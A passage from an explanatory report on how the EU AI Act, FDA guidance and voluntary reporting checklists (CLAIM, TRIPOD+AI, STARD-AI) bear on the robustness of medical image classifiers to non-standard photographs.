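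A classifier on sale before August 2028 may avoid the new duties for longer. *Legal 500's The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the high-risk rules will cover such systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities come under a separate rule, which could matter for public hospitals. It also advises companies not to count on another postponement. Manufacturers still have to address robustness during the delay, because EU device law already requires them to show that their software performs reliably in its intended use.

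Reporting checklists are recommendations from researchers, though a journal can insist on them. They concern how a study is written up.

| Document | Status | Relevance to non-standard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft | Evidence and risk management over the device's life |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, non-binding | Retraining and other updates after authorisation |
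| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to the relevant medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Accuracy and robustness |
| CLAIM 2024 | Voluntary checklist for AI in medical imaging | Includes robustness analysis and analysis of failures |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Voluntary checklist for prediction models | Includes calibration |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Voluntary checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy | Builds on STARD 2015, which covers how researchers handled inconclusive results |

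The STARD item is particularly relevant to quality filters because a rejected photograph is an inconclusive result. But a developer could complete all three checklists for a study that used only posed photographs in good light. A hospital considering a classifier should therefore also ask for the statement of capture conditions and the results for patients photographed as they lay, without being repositioned.
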